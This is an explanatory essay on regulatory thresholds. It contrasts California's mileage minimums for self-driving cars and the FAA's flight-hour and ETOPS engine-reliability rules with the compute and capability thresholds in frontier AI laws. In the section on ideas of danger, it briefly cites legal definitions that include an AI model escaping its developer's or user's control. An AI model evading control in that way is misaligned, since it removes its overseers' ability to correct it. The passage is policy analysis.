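# Deployment experience or capability: which should trigger the regulation of AI?

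## What are the two kinds of threshold, and how do they differ?

A regulatory threshold is a rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and changes the legal position of whoever passes it. Legislators use thresholds in almost every field. The Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely once they have $250 billion in assets, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. Regulators use two kinds of threshold for AI products, and California law includes both.

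In California, passing a threshold gives a robotaxi company more freedom but gives an AI developer more duties. A robotaxi company must log test miles with a human driver in the seat, 50,000 in most cases, before it may apply for a permit to test without the driver. A company needs no such permit to train a large AI model, but once the training run passes 10^26 arithmetic operations, it must publish certain facts about the model when it releases it and report serious safety incidents to the state.

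The mileage requirement is an experience threshold, a minimum operating record that a company must build before the law allows wider use. The operation count is a compute threshold. The related capability threshold attaches extra duties or safeguards to a level of tested ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Regulators of cars, aircraft and drugs rely heavily on experience. Rules for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available, mostly rely on compute or capability, though it is not obvious that they should.

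### Opposite directions

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold more narrowly, as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity of interest with a value and gives those above the value more regulatory scrutiny than those below. Under this definition, more of the quantity always brings more scrutiny, which fits the AI developer but not the robotaxi company, for whom more miles bring fewer restrictions. The report sorts the possible thresholds for AI developers into four families: features of the company (such as head count), the cost of development, the properties of the model, and its impact (such as the number of users). None of the four includes a record of safe operation.

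An experience threshold starts with a ban. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, issued by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), prohibits driving in autonomous mode on public roads except as its rules permit. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley, lists three stages, each with its own permit: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and full deployment. A company needs test miles to move up a stage, but miles alone are far from sufficient. It must also hand over data on failures and collisions, and the DMV may ask for more. If testing poses an imminent hazard, the DMV must immediately suspend, revoke or restrict the permit.

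California's AI law contains no general ban and requires no permit, according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) (AGORA is an online archive of AI legislation). A developer must publish its report on a new frontier model before or at release, but no official has to approve it. The duties begin early, since they cover a developer that has started a training run and intends to pass the limit, but they are duties to disclose and report and, for the largest companies, to write and follow a safety framework. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), legislators left risk management to the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, and gave public bodies the job of checking the companies' claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three states, reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws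 built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The difference matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody knows whether a driverless car is safe, it stays off the road and the company bears the delay. A new AI model goes on sale even if nobody knows whether it is safe, so the public bears any risk. Requiring evidence before release can keep good products from people who would have benefited, while allowing release without it can let bad products through before anyone discovers the problem.

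Legislators can choose whether a product is allowed or prohibited by default, and they have changed the default before. In 1937 an American firm cleared a liquid medicine for sale after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) opens with this story and proposes the same change for frontier AI. Under its scheme, called approval regulation, a firm could not market a model, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator had approved it on the basis of experiments. A compute threshold would determine which models need approval, so passing a FLOP count would bring a prohibition. Compute thresholds have so far been paired with disclosure, but this scheme shows that the choice of what to measure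 is separate from the choice of default. The pairing with disclosure may also change in practice. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft federal bill that would add a power to stop a release, though it was still under negotiation in September 2026.

### Two ideas of danger

The two directions reflect different beliefs about what makes a product dangerous. An experience threshold suits a product that hurts people when it fails. The maker of a self-driving car, its passengers and nearby pedestrians all want the car to drive safely, and the open question is how often it will fail to. Deployment can answer that, at least in part, because people can observe the failures.

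A capability or compute threshold suits a product that could hurt people by working well. California's AI law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Unlike a car, which gets safer as it drives better, a model becomes more dangerous as it gives better answers to someone who asks for weapon instructions. A long history of satisfied customers does little to reduce that danger.

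The division between the two kinds is not clean. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the main defence of compute as a regulatory measure, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that more capable models are riskier because people can misuse them for worse ends and will rely on them more heavily. They add in a footnote that capability also makes a model more accurate and harder to trick, which lowers the risk of ordinary failure, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. Loss of control is also hard to classify, because a model that evades its developer's control has failed, but how much harm follows depends on what it can do.

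### Thresholds that count users

Some rules set reach thresholds, which measure how widely a product is used but not the results of that use. Annex XIII of the European Union's AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model is among the most powerful. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one criterion is a high impact on the market "due to its reach", which the Commission presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to the model. The next criterion is the number of registered end-users. The EU's Digital Services Act also sets a reach threshold, at 45 million monthly users, for online platforms and search engines.

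Reach is easy to confuse with experience because both grow with use, but they have opposite effects in law. A robotaxi company that completes its test miles may apply for more freedom, whereas a developer that signs up its ten-thousandth business customer in Europe moves closer to extra obligations, however well the model has performed for existing customers. The business-user criterion requires only that the provider has made the model available, not that anyone has used it. Such rules exist because many people would suffer at once if a widely used product went wrong. That is a sensible reason to watch a product closely, but a product's reach doesn't show how likely it is to go wrong.

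### What regulators measure

Training an AI model means feeding it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its predictions. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of the arithmetic involved, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations, whereas a computer's speed is the number it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26. Regulators care about the total because researchers have found patterns, known as scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be able to do more.

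In a capability evaluation, the developer or an outside body tests directly whether a model can do something dangerous, such as answer expert questions about viruses or find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference between the groups shows what the model adds. When a model succeeds at a test, the tester knows that it has the ability, but when it fails, the tester may not have asked in the right way. Heim and Koessler therefore want testers to try further training and other enhancements to bring out all that the model can do. Developers use the results in decisions such as whether to release a model. Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company could release a model if its abilities fell far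 enough below the capability thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

A safety case is an argument rather than a number such as a mileage count or a test score. The California rulebook defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that an automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The manufacturer has to explain how people will use the vehicle, how it tested the system against known and unknown hazards, and what happens after an incident. For driverless vehicles, it must also describe the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the vehicle is meant to drive. The company must show how the evidence supports the claim, and a regulator can challenge that reasoning as well as the evidence. A safety case can use either an operating record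 or a set of capability evaluations as evidence. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts whether a developer whose model passes a capability threshold should have to prepare a safety case.

### Four tests for a threshold

Bommasani and colleagues compare possible threshold quantities by when each becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. California's AI law requires the state's Department of Technology to weigh much the same three factors when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year. Heim and Koessler add that the quantity should track risk and be hard to evade. Four tests cover most of these criteria, and they apply to test miles as well as to FLOP.

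Thresholds differ in whether they can be measured before harm occurs. Training compute can be, because developers estimate it before an expensive run begins. A capability evaluation requires a model to test, and reach is known only after release. An operating record can be built only through use, so other road users bear some risk while a self-driving car company gathers its evidence. The human driver in the test car is there to keep that risk small.

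The thresholds also differ in how closely they track the harm that people fear. Compute tracks it indirectly. It correlates with prediction error, which correlates with ability, which correlates with risk, and because every link is loose, Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy". Capability evaluations track harm more closely, although *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that capability thresholds often neglect factors outside the model, including who might want to misuse it. Miles driven track crashes about as directly as any measure could, provided that crashes are common enough to show up.

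When a product changes, evidence about last year's version may not hold for this year's. California's driving rules require a company with a driverless permit to apply again for any of seven kinds of change, and set a separate minimum of test miles. Developers also keep improving AI models after the main training run, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler would still count only the compute used in the main run, because measuring every later version would be impractical. California's AI law also counts the compute used for later modifications.

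Companies have different incentives to manipulate the two kinds of threshold. A company that must reach an experience threshold may be tempted to pile up easy miles, while one that wants to stay below a capability threshold has little reason to test its model hard. Heim and Koessler consider compute difficult to manipulate, because a developer that cuts it will generally end up with a weaker model, whereas a benchmark score can move without much change in what the model can do. Among the 166 experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2024, some praised compute thresholds as easy to measure and verify, and others thought them open to gaming. The risk of manipulation also depends on who does the measuring. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders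 could not tell whether a company was breaking the rule or was not covered by it.

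## How do self-driving car permits turn test miles into permission?

In California, a company must drive enough test miles before it can apply for a permit, and officials at the Department of Motor Vehicles then decide whether to grant it. The department adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. Some provisions took effect at once and others follow in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules introduced fixed mileage minimums, which the department proposed in 2025 and explained in its *Initial Statement of Reasons*. They also ended the state's ban on self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which had kept out driverless freight trucks.

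### Three permits

In California, a company starts with a DMV permit to test with a driver at the wheel. Before a vehicle goes onto a public road, the company must test it under controlled conditions that resemble its operational design domain. The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The test driver needs three years without an at-fault injury crash and ten without a drunk-driving conviction, and must watch both the road and the system and be ready to take over immediately. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not charge them.

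After 50,000 miles in autonomous mode under that permit, the company may apply to test without a driver. The miles must come from public roads "throughout" the operational design domain, though the rules set no proportions for, say, night driving or rain. In its application, the company reports its total mileage and, for the past year, its system failures, crashes reported to the federal road safety agency, and hard braking. Hard braking counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The company must also explain how the car will bring itself to a controlled stop if its system fails, and certify that there is a link to remote staff who can help.

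The last permit is for deployment, which includes selling or leasing the vehicles and charging for rides or freight. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 test miles for it, with nobody at the wheel. (A car that will still need a driver after launch can qualify with miles driven under the first permit.) A driverless car therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can earn money, and a driverless truck at least 1,000,000, according to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog. Testing permits expire after two years unless the company renews them, while a deployment permit has no end date.

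The minimums vary with the type of vehicle:

| Vehicle | Miles with a driver, before driverless testing | Driverless miles, before driverless deployment | Miles before a major change to a permit | Miles allowed from other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | None |
| Low-speed (top speed of 20 to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Heavy (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 400,000 of each 500,000; 200,000 of the 250,000 |

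The California DMV counts test miles driven in other states only for heavy vehicles. Light vehicles drive in city centres and on local streets, and the department considers places such as San Francisco too complex for driving in another state to substitute for driving there. Trucks spend most of their time on freeways, which differ less from state to state. They must still drive 100,000 miles of each phase in California, because the department considers the freeways around Los Angeles, Long Beach and the Bay Area unusual.

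Miles from another state count only if the company drove them in the same or a "comparable" operational design domain and supplies the data on crashes, failures and braking that California would have required. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that comparable roads need not be identical but must be similar in features such as road type, speed, climate and signs. The miles may be of any age, even from before the rules existed.

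### Where the numbers came from

The department based the 50,000-mile minimum on testing data from manufacturers whose applications for driverless testing it had already approved. It chose 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles because they run on more limited routes. It set the minimum for trucks at 500,000 miles based on how far fleets had driven in tests in other states, and on the longer routes and higher speeds of trucking.

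The 50,000-mile minimum roughly matches what earlier applicants had done, so it reflects whatever the department got right or wrong in approving them. It was not calculated from the number of miles needed to show that a vehicle crashes less often than some acceptable rate, and it is too small to reveal much about crashes as rare as fatal ones.

The department claims only that its minimums show a company has enough experience "to apply for a Driverless Testing Permit". It decides each application case by case, based on everything the company has submitted and not on the minimum alone. On this account, the mileage requirement keeps out companies that have barely started and ensures that officials have some operating data to examine alongside the rest of the application.

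### The decision itself

Every application for a new testing or deployment permit must describe the company's safety case, which has to cover five areas: functional safety, "safety of the intended function", artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety concerns malfunctions, while safety of the intended function concerns hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as glare blinding a camera.

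The description must explain how the evidence supports the company's argument, but it need not contain all the evidence, because that may be highly technical and voluminous, according to the California DMV's final statement. The department may bring in outside experts to review the case. It did not prescribe a technical standard because it found that no single one covers automated driving, so each company names the standards and methods it followed.

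The legal standard for deployment is whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The department must approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies it that the system poses no such risk. The previous standard was whether the vehicles "are safe to operate on public roads". The new wording is more realistic, since no vehicle is free of risk, but it is no more precise. As Inside Global Tech notes, the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". A company can therefore work out exactly when it may apply, but not what crash record would be good enough.

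The department can also restrict, suspend or revoke a permit. It may cut the size of a fleet, shrink the area or hours in which it runs, bar it from certain roads or weather, or require the company to put a person back in the vehicle. It normally gives 15 days' notice of a suspension or revocation to a company that is testing and 30 days' to one that has deployed. It can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely if the vehicles keep running until an investigation ends. A company that has misrepresented safety information can also lose its deployment permit immediately, and the department can suspend vehicles subject to an open federal recall of their driving system.

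A company that has lost a testing permit must stop testing until it has described how it dealt with the problem. After a deployment suspension, the department must be satisfied with the company's response. Neither procedure requires new test miles, so a company can lose its permission after a serious failure but keep the record that helped it qualify.

### What the record attaches to

The miles belong to a company's whole fleet, and the permit covers a set of driving conditions. Under the California DMV's testing rules, the seven changes for which a company with a driverless permit must apply again are:

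- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours of operation
- the removal or alteration of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle

For light vehicles, each such application requires at least 25,000 miles with a test driver in the car. The department set this at half the original minimum because the company has already been through a full review. Low-speed vehicles must drive another 10,000 miles, the same as their original minimum. The deployment rules contain a nearly identical list and the same mileage, but a deployed company may drive its miles with or without a test driver. It must also update its safety case, for which it may use simulations as well as road tests.

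Neither list includes software updates. Five of the seven changes concern where, when or how fast the vehicle drives, and the other two are its level of automation and its model. The permit fixes the driving conditions closely, but the company could install a software update across the fleet without driving any new test miles if the update did not alter any of the listed features.

A company must state the software version on each vehicle when it applies for a permit, so that the California DMV can track risks by version. The DMV can also ask for the version number when it investigates an incident. These records help officials trace a fault after it appears, but they do not link the test miles to a particular version. A company could drive most of its 50,000 miles on old versions and then remove the driver from cars running a version that had driven very few.

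Once vehicles are on sale, the rules encourage updates. The company must certify that it will make updates available at least annually, or as necessary to improve safety. If someone else owns or leases the vehicle, the company must not let it drive itself until the owner has installed the updates the company has validated and released. These rules make sense if new software is generally safer than old, which is probably true, but an update can also introduce a fault.

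If every update required fresh test miles, a company that found a dangerous fault would have to keep running the faulty version, or take its vehicles off the road, while it gathered miles on the repair. A milder requirement in the California DMV's draft would have made companies resubmit their safety case within ten business days of any material change to it. The department dropped this after commenters objected that nobody could tell what counted as "material" and that constant filing would be a burden. A company now describes its safety case when it applies for a permit, renews a testing permit or seeks a listed change, and otherwise only if the department asks. Since deployment permits do not expire, a service that stays within its approved conditions could change its software for years without a scheduled review.

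### San Francisco's objections

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, in the city where robotaxis have been most visible, thought the draft far too weak. Its *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) first criticized the minimum mileage as too low. A hundred cars that each drive 25 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in 20 days. At that rate, a company could go from testing with a driver to a full driverless service in less than two months. For comparison, vehicles on the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland cover more than 50,000 miles in a single three-hour morning peak.

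The agency wanted at least 1 million miles under each permit and called that figure a bare minimum. At the same pace, the fleet of a hundred cars would need 400 days for each phase, while a fleet ten times as large would need 40. The letter cited Cruise, a robotaxi company whose car hit and dragged a pedestrian, as proof that serious defects can remain after millions of miles of testing. That example supports a higher minimum, but it also suggests that 1 million miles would not have been enough.

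The agency's other main objection, which would apply whatever the mileage, was that the rules set no level of performance a company must reach while completing the miles. It pointed out that a company could name all of California as its operational design domain, drive the length of the state and back 30 times, submit the paperwork and be eligible to deploy. It wanted the department to limit the rates of collisions, injuries, deaths, stalled vehicles and disengagements (moments when the self-driving system switches off). It also wanted a definition of "unreasonable risk", and suggested comparing the vehicle with an attentive, unimpaired human driver in the same conditions.

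The California DMV kept its minimums. Knight-Swift, a trucking company, had made the same complaint, that 500,000 miles were too few to compare a driverless truck with a manned one. In its final statement, the DMV replied that 500,000 was sufficient, citing fleet mileage in other states and the longer, faster routes of trucks. It had given the same reasons for the draft. They explain how it chose the number, but not whether that many miles can support the comparison Knight-Swift had in mind.

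When Daimler Truck asked for a performance-based framework, the department agreed that one was essential and replied that the final rules emphasise "outcome-oriented standards rather than prescriptive mandates". Its examples were the safety case and the new reports on system failures and stalled vehicles. These give officials information about outcomes, but they don't set a crash rate that a company must beat.

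The department moved away from what San Francisco had asked for on disengagements, the times when autonomous mode switches off. It had required companies to report every disengagement, and the industry opposed any expansion of these reports. The department removed them because, it said, they included routine and precautionary takeovers and offered little insight into safety. During testing, companies now report only takeovers made because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. There is a good argument for this change, since counting every takeover makes a car with a cautious test driver look worse. But the narrower measure depends on how someone classifies the cause of each takeover.

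San Francisco got some of what it wanted. The draft rules asked applicants for little more than a count of the past year's collisions, but the final rules require the full reports they filed with the federal agency. The final rules also confirm that the department may consult outside experts, though the city had wanted companies to pay for independent reviewers. One of the city's complaints about the data still applies. An application combines all the miles a company has ever driven with only the past year's crashes and failures, so dividing crashes and failures by miles makes the vehicle look safer than it is. The department can avoid this error during testing, because companies also report their miles and system failures every month.

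The two agencies disagree about how far to trust officials' judgement. If officials examine each safety case rigorously, a low minimum does little harm, because a weak applicant will fail at the next step. San Francisco doubted that the department had the staff to do this, since safety cases often run to hundreds of pages and application fees are a few thousand dollars. Without a published standard, outsiders would also find it hard to tell a careful approval from a careless one.

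### States without a mileage minimum

California's rules are more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states that have embraced self-driving vehicles, according to Carrier Atlas, a trucking website. Texas, for example, sets no mileage minimum. Under its 2025 law, a company needs the state's authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, and it qualifies largely by certifying things such as the vehicles' ability to obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails. Federal rules do not set a mileage minimum either. The federal agency sets standards for how vehicles are built and collects crash reports, but it leaves the licensing of driverless services to the states.

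State rules have affected where companies test. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that California, though home to several autonomous trucking firms, had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules in place. The cause was California's ban on heavy autonomous vehicles, not its mileage requirement, which did not yet exist. Mishra (2026) recounts that in 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept heavy driverless trucks off the state's roads, and the department then worked on rules to allow them. Meanwhile, many Californian companies tested their largest trucks in states such as Texas. Those miles can now make up as much as four-fifths of the total that a company needs at each phase in California.

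## How does aviation use flying hours to grant permission?

American aviation rules require every new type of aircraft to fly a minimum number of hours. For twin-engine airliners on routes far from an airport, regulators also publish a limit on how often the engines may fail. California, by contrast, sets the number of test miles for self-driving cars but not the crash rate they must achieve over those miles.

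### Minimum hours for every new design

Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new design, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft works reliably in the air. The FAA's flight-test rule, 14 CFR 21.35, requires at least 300 hours of this "function and reliability" flying if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no approved aircraft has used, and at least 150 hours otherwise. Gliders and the simplest light aircraft are exempt. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same two figures.

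The flying hours are required in addition to the engineering work. Before the flights begin, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets the structural rules, complete the ground tests and confirm that the aircraft matches the design under review. The manufacturer must stop flying if the test pilot refuses to continue, or if it finds a breach of the rules that would make more testing too dangerous, and it cannot resume until it has corrected the problem.

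Three hundred hours cannot show how often an engine fails. Modern airliner engines shut down in flight about once in 100,000 hours, and a twin-engine aircraft would put only 600 hours on its engines during the programme. The FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011), which extended the requirement to small turbine aircraft, says the purpose is to find faults that would otherwise appear very early in an aircraft's life. Cessna objected that the flying was unlikely to find anything new on a simple, well-developed aircraft with a proven engine. The FAA estimated that a typical programme would cost $317,000 and avoid about $1.8 million in later costs. It supported the estimate with the service record of one small jet, the Eclipse EA-500, and a commenter argued that an experienced manufacturer would not have had the same problems. The FAA replied that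 an applicant's expertise was not a factor, so a firm with a long record of good designs must fly the same minimum as a new one.

eCFR's *Aircraft proving tests* (14 CFR 121.163) requires airlines to fly at least 100 hours of proving tests on a type of aircraft new to airline service, "in addition to the airplane certification tests". The proving tests include flights into a representative number of airports along the routes. The FAA can reduce the total if the airline shows that it is proficient, but it cannot waive the ten hours required at night. The airline may carry cargo during the tests but not ordinary passengers. If a manufacturer later fits a different type of engine, or makes changes that materially affect how the aircraft flies, the airline normally needs another 50 hours for each kind of operation.

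### From 60 minutes to 180

A twin-engine airliner that passes all these tests is still restricted in the routes it can fly, because if one engine stops, it has to reach an airport on the other. American rules therefore keep twins within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at one-engine speed, unless the FAA authorises longer flying times. The system for authorising them is called ETOPS, originally an abbreviation for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

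The FAA has gradually let twin-engine planes fly farther from airports, according to the history in the rule that turned its years of guidance into regulation (FAA, 2007). The first exceptions to its usual limit, in 1977, allowed flights in the Caribbean up to 75 minutes from an airport. Airlines then wanted to fly these planes between the United States and Europe, and in 1985 the FAA explained how they could qualify for 120 minutes. In 1988 it raised the maximum to 180 minutes and introduced numerical limits on engine failures. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific, but only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. The 2007 rule allowed still longer diversions on some remote routes. Flights under these extended operations (ETOPS) permissions grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

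The FAA measures reliability by the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine-hours. One hour of flight in a twin-engine plane counts as two engine-hours.

The engine shutdown rate has to fall as the distance from an airport grows. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a twin on an eight-hour flight has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of losing an engine. The chance that the other engine then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the two failures are independent, the flight has roughly one chance in 50 million of losing both engines, even if it is never closer than three hours to an airport. A longer diversion raises the second probability, and a less reliable engine raises both. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a mechanic can disable both engines by making the same mistake on each. ETOPS maintenance rules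 therefore limit doing the same work on both engines during one visit.

### Approval by service record

The FAA approves the aircraft and the airline separately. Aircraft approval covers one combination of airframe and engine, so the same model with another manufacturer's engines needs its own assessment. The aircraft must also meet design standards, however many hours it has flown. For example, it needs at least three independent sources of electrical power and a system that can suppress a cargo fire for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

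The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* covers Appendix K to Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, which lets a manufacturer choose among three methods of showing engine reliability. Under the service experience method, the world fleet of that airplane-engine combination must have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours. A fleet of 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take about four months. The FAA may accept fewer hours if something else compensates, such as experience with another aircraft, but the aircraft under review must supply a significant part of the total.

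The world fleet must also have a low enough shutdown rate:

| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns this would mean in 250,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 or 13 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2 or 3 |

The rate is a 12-month rolling average. Each month the manufacturer adds the latest shutdowns and engine-hours and drops those from the same month a year earlier. An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify for 120 minutes only if the manufacturer lists corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

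The manufacturer must also list every engine shutdown, on the ground or in the air, and every time an engine kept running but did not give the thrust the crew wanted. Each entry gives the engine's serial number and history, the phase of flight, the weather and the cause. The manufacturer reports aborted take-offs, diversions and unscheduled engine removals as well.

The manufacturer must then correct each known cause and show that the correction is effective. The corrections go into a document on configuration, maintenance and procedures, which sets the standard an aircraft must meet to fly ETOPS routes. The manufacturer need not correct a fault if it cannot find the cause, if no fix is technically feasible, or if the fleet's rate is already at or below 0.02 (0.01 for diversions of more than 180 minutes). The FAA therefore often approves a corrected version of the aircraft that built the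 record. If the corrections work, the record understates the approved version's reliability.

The airline has to build experience too. Under the 1988 guidance, it normally needed 12 consecutive months with the aircraft before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that distance before it could fly 180. The FAA could shorten these periods or accept equivalent experience. The clearest experience requirement in the current rule, the FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121*, is for flying more than 240 minutes from an airport. The airline needs 24 consecutive months of ETOPS at 180 minutes or more, including at least 12 consecutive months at 240 minutes with the same combination of airframe and engine.

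### Keeping the approval

A manufacturer has to keep the fleet's record good after approval. The FAA requires the makers of the aircraft and the engine to report shutdowns and the world-fleet shutdown rate every month, or every quarter once the rate is satisfactory. They must investigate any shutdown caused by the design and tell airlines how to keep the rate within the limit. If the rate exceeds the limit, the FAA asks them what they are doing about it. If their answer is inadequate, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that requires corrections or withdraws the ETOPS approval. It can do this even if no single fault is dangerous, as long as the faults together make the rate unacceptably high.

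The FAA treats the engine shutdown rate more cautiously for an individual airline. Its 2007 rule compares two airlines whose twin-engine aircraft each fly ten hours a day. One has 100 aircraft, which accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year, so it can have seven shutdowns and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. The other has ten aircraft and 73,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown puts it at 0.014. Because the rate covers 12 months, the small airline would remain over the limit for a year even with no further shutdowns.

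The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high shutdown rate. The airline must investigate each shutdown and report its steps to prevent another. If shutdowns continue and the FAA finds a common cause or a systemic problem, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline fixes the problem. This protects small airlines from bad luck, but it means no published rate automatically ends an airline's approval.

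### The Boeing 777

While developing the 777, Boeing asked the FAA to approve the aircraft for ETOPS at the same time as the basic design. The service experience method made that impossible, since a new aircraft has no service record. The FAA had long believed that only airline service would reveal certain problems, but several recent aircraft had been reliable from the start. In May 1994 the FAA issued special conditions that let Boeing seek 180-minute ETOPS approval without the usual record.

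In the Federal Register (2003), the FAA described five elements that together took the place of the record, none sufficient alone. Boeing had to design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns, and show that it had removed the causes of trouble on its earlier aircraft. It had to run an engine of each type through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and fly an aircraft with each engine type for 1,000 flights. The failures in flight testing had to be similar in type and frequency to those expected of aircraft already approved for 180 minutes. Finally, Boeing had to run a system for reporting and correcting problems, which continued after approval.

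The FAA approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines on 30 May 1995, and the aircraft entered service in June. Versions with General Electric and Rolls-Royce engines followed in October 1996. Each engine type went at least its first year without an in-flight shutdown. Shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018 for Pratt & Whitney, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce and 0.021 for General Electric, whose engines exceeded the 0.02 limit for one month.

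The shutdown rates were good, but the FAA was still worried about engine problems. It listed 24 on 777s between October 1995 and November 1998, including cracked parts, oil leaks and a failed bearing. Many did not lead to a shutdown but could have in other circumstances, and the rates would have been significantly higher if all of them had. In one case a crew shut down an engine because someone had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line while upgrading the fleet.

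The FAA reviewed the test data and found that the 3,000-flight engine tests could have revealed most of the early faults. Inspectors had seen some of the same conditions when they took the test engines apart, but they classed them as minor deviations, and nobody investigated how they might develop. In 2003 the FAA began requiring a complete teardown and an analysis of whether each abnormality could lead to a shutdown.

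The FAA also dropped the 1,000-flight requirement. Engines fail most often during take-off and climb, so many short flights had seemed a good way to provoke failures, but only 91 of the 1,000 flights lasted two hours or more. The FAA replaced the requirement with a demonstration that the aircraft could handle long flights and diversions in realistic conditions. It accepted that establishing a design's reliability with much confidence would take far more data than a test programme could provide.

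The current Early ETOPS method in Appendix K grew out of these conditions. The manufacturer must design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns. If it relies on analysis, it must aim for the same shutdown rates as in the service experience method, 0.02 for diversions of up to 180 minutes and 0.01 for longer ones. After approval, it must track and resolve problems for the first 250,000 engine-hours, and for longer if a twin's shutdown rate is not yet low and stable. The service experience method requires the same number of engine-hours before approval.

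Early approval can still take a long time. Boeing's next large twin, the 777X, has no airline record because it has not entered service. In September 2026, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company could not get authorisation to start ETOPS work until it had completed the certification plan for an engine seal (Vasile, *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming 'Very Soon,' Boeing CEO Says*, 2026). The engine's maker was confident that the seal would not delay entry into service in 2027 (KSL, *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*, 2026). By November, though, certification was heading for another delay (Aviation Week, *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*, 2026).

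### A mixture of record and engineering

In 1994 Boeing asked for similar treatment for a new generation of its smaller 737, but without all the flight tests. The FAA refused, because the 777 had not yet proved that early approval worked. Boeing put the 737 through much of the 777 programme anyway, and the FAA later agreed to consider it after 15,000 engine-hours of service instead of 250,000, because the engines were developed from a very reliable family, the ground tests had gone well, and the 777 was doing well in service.

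The new 737 entered service in December 1997 and reached 15,000 hours the following April without an in-flight shutdown. On 9 May, before the FAA had finished its assessment, an engine shut down. There was another shutdown that month, three in June and one in July. At the end of June the shutdown rate was 0.085, above the 0.05 limit for 120 minutes. The six shutdowns had three root causes, and the growing fleet accumulated hours so quickly that new failures appeared before the manufacturers could correct the known ones.

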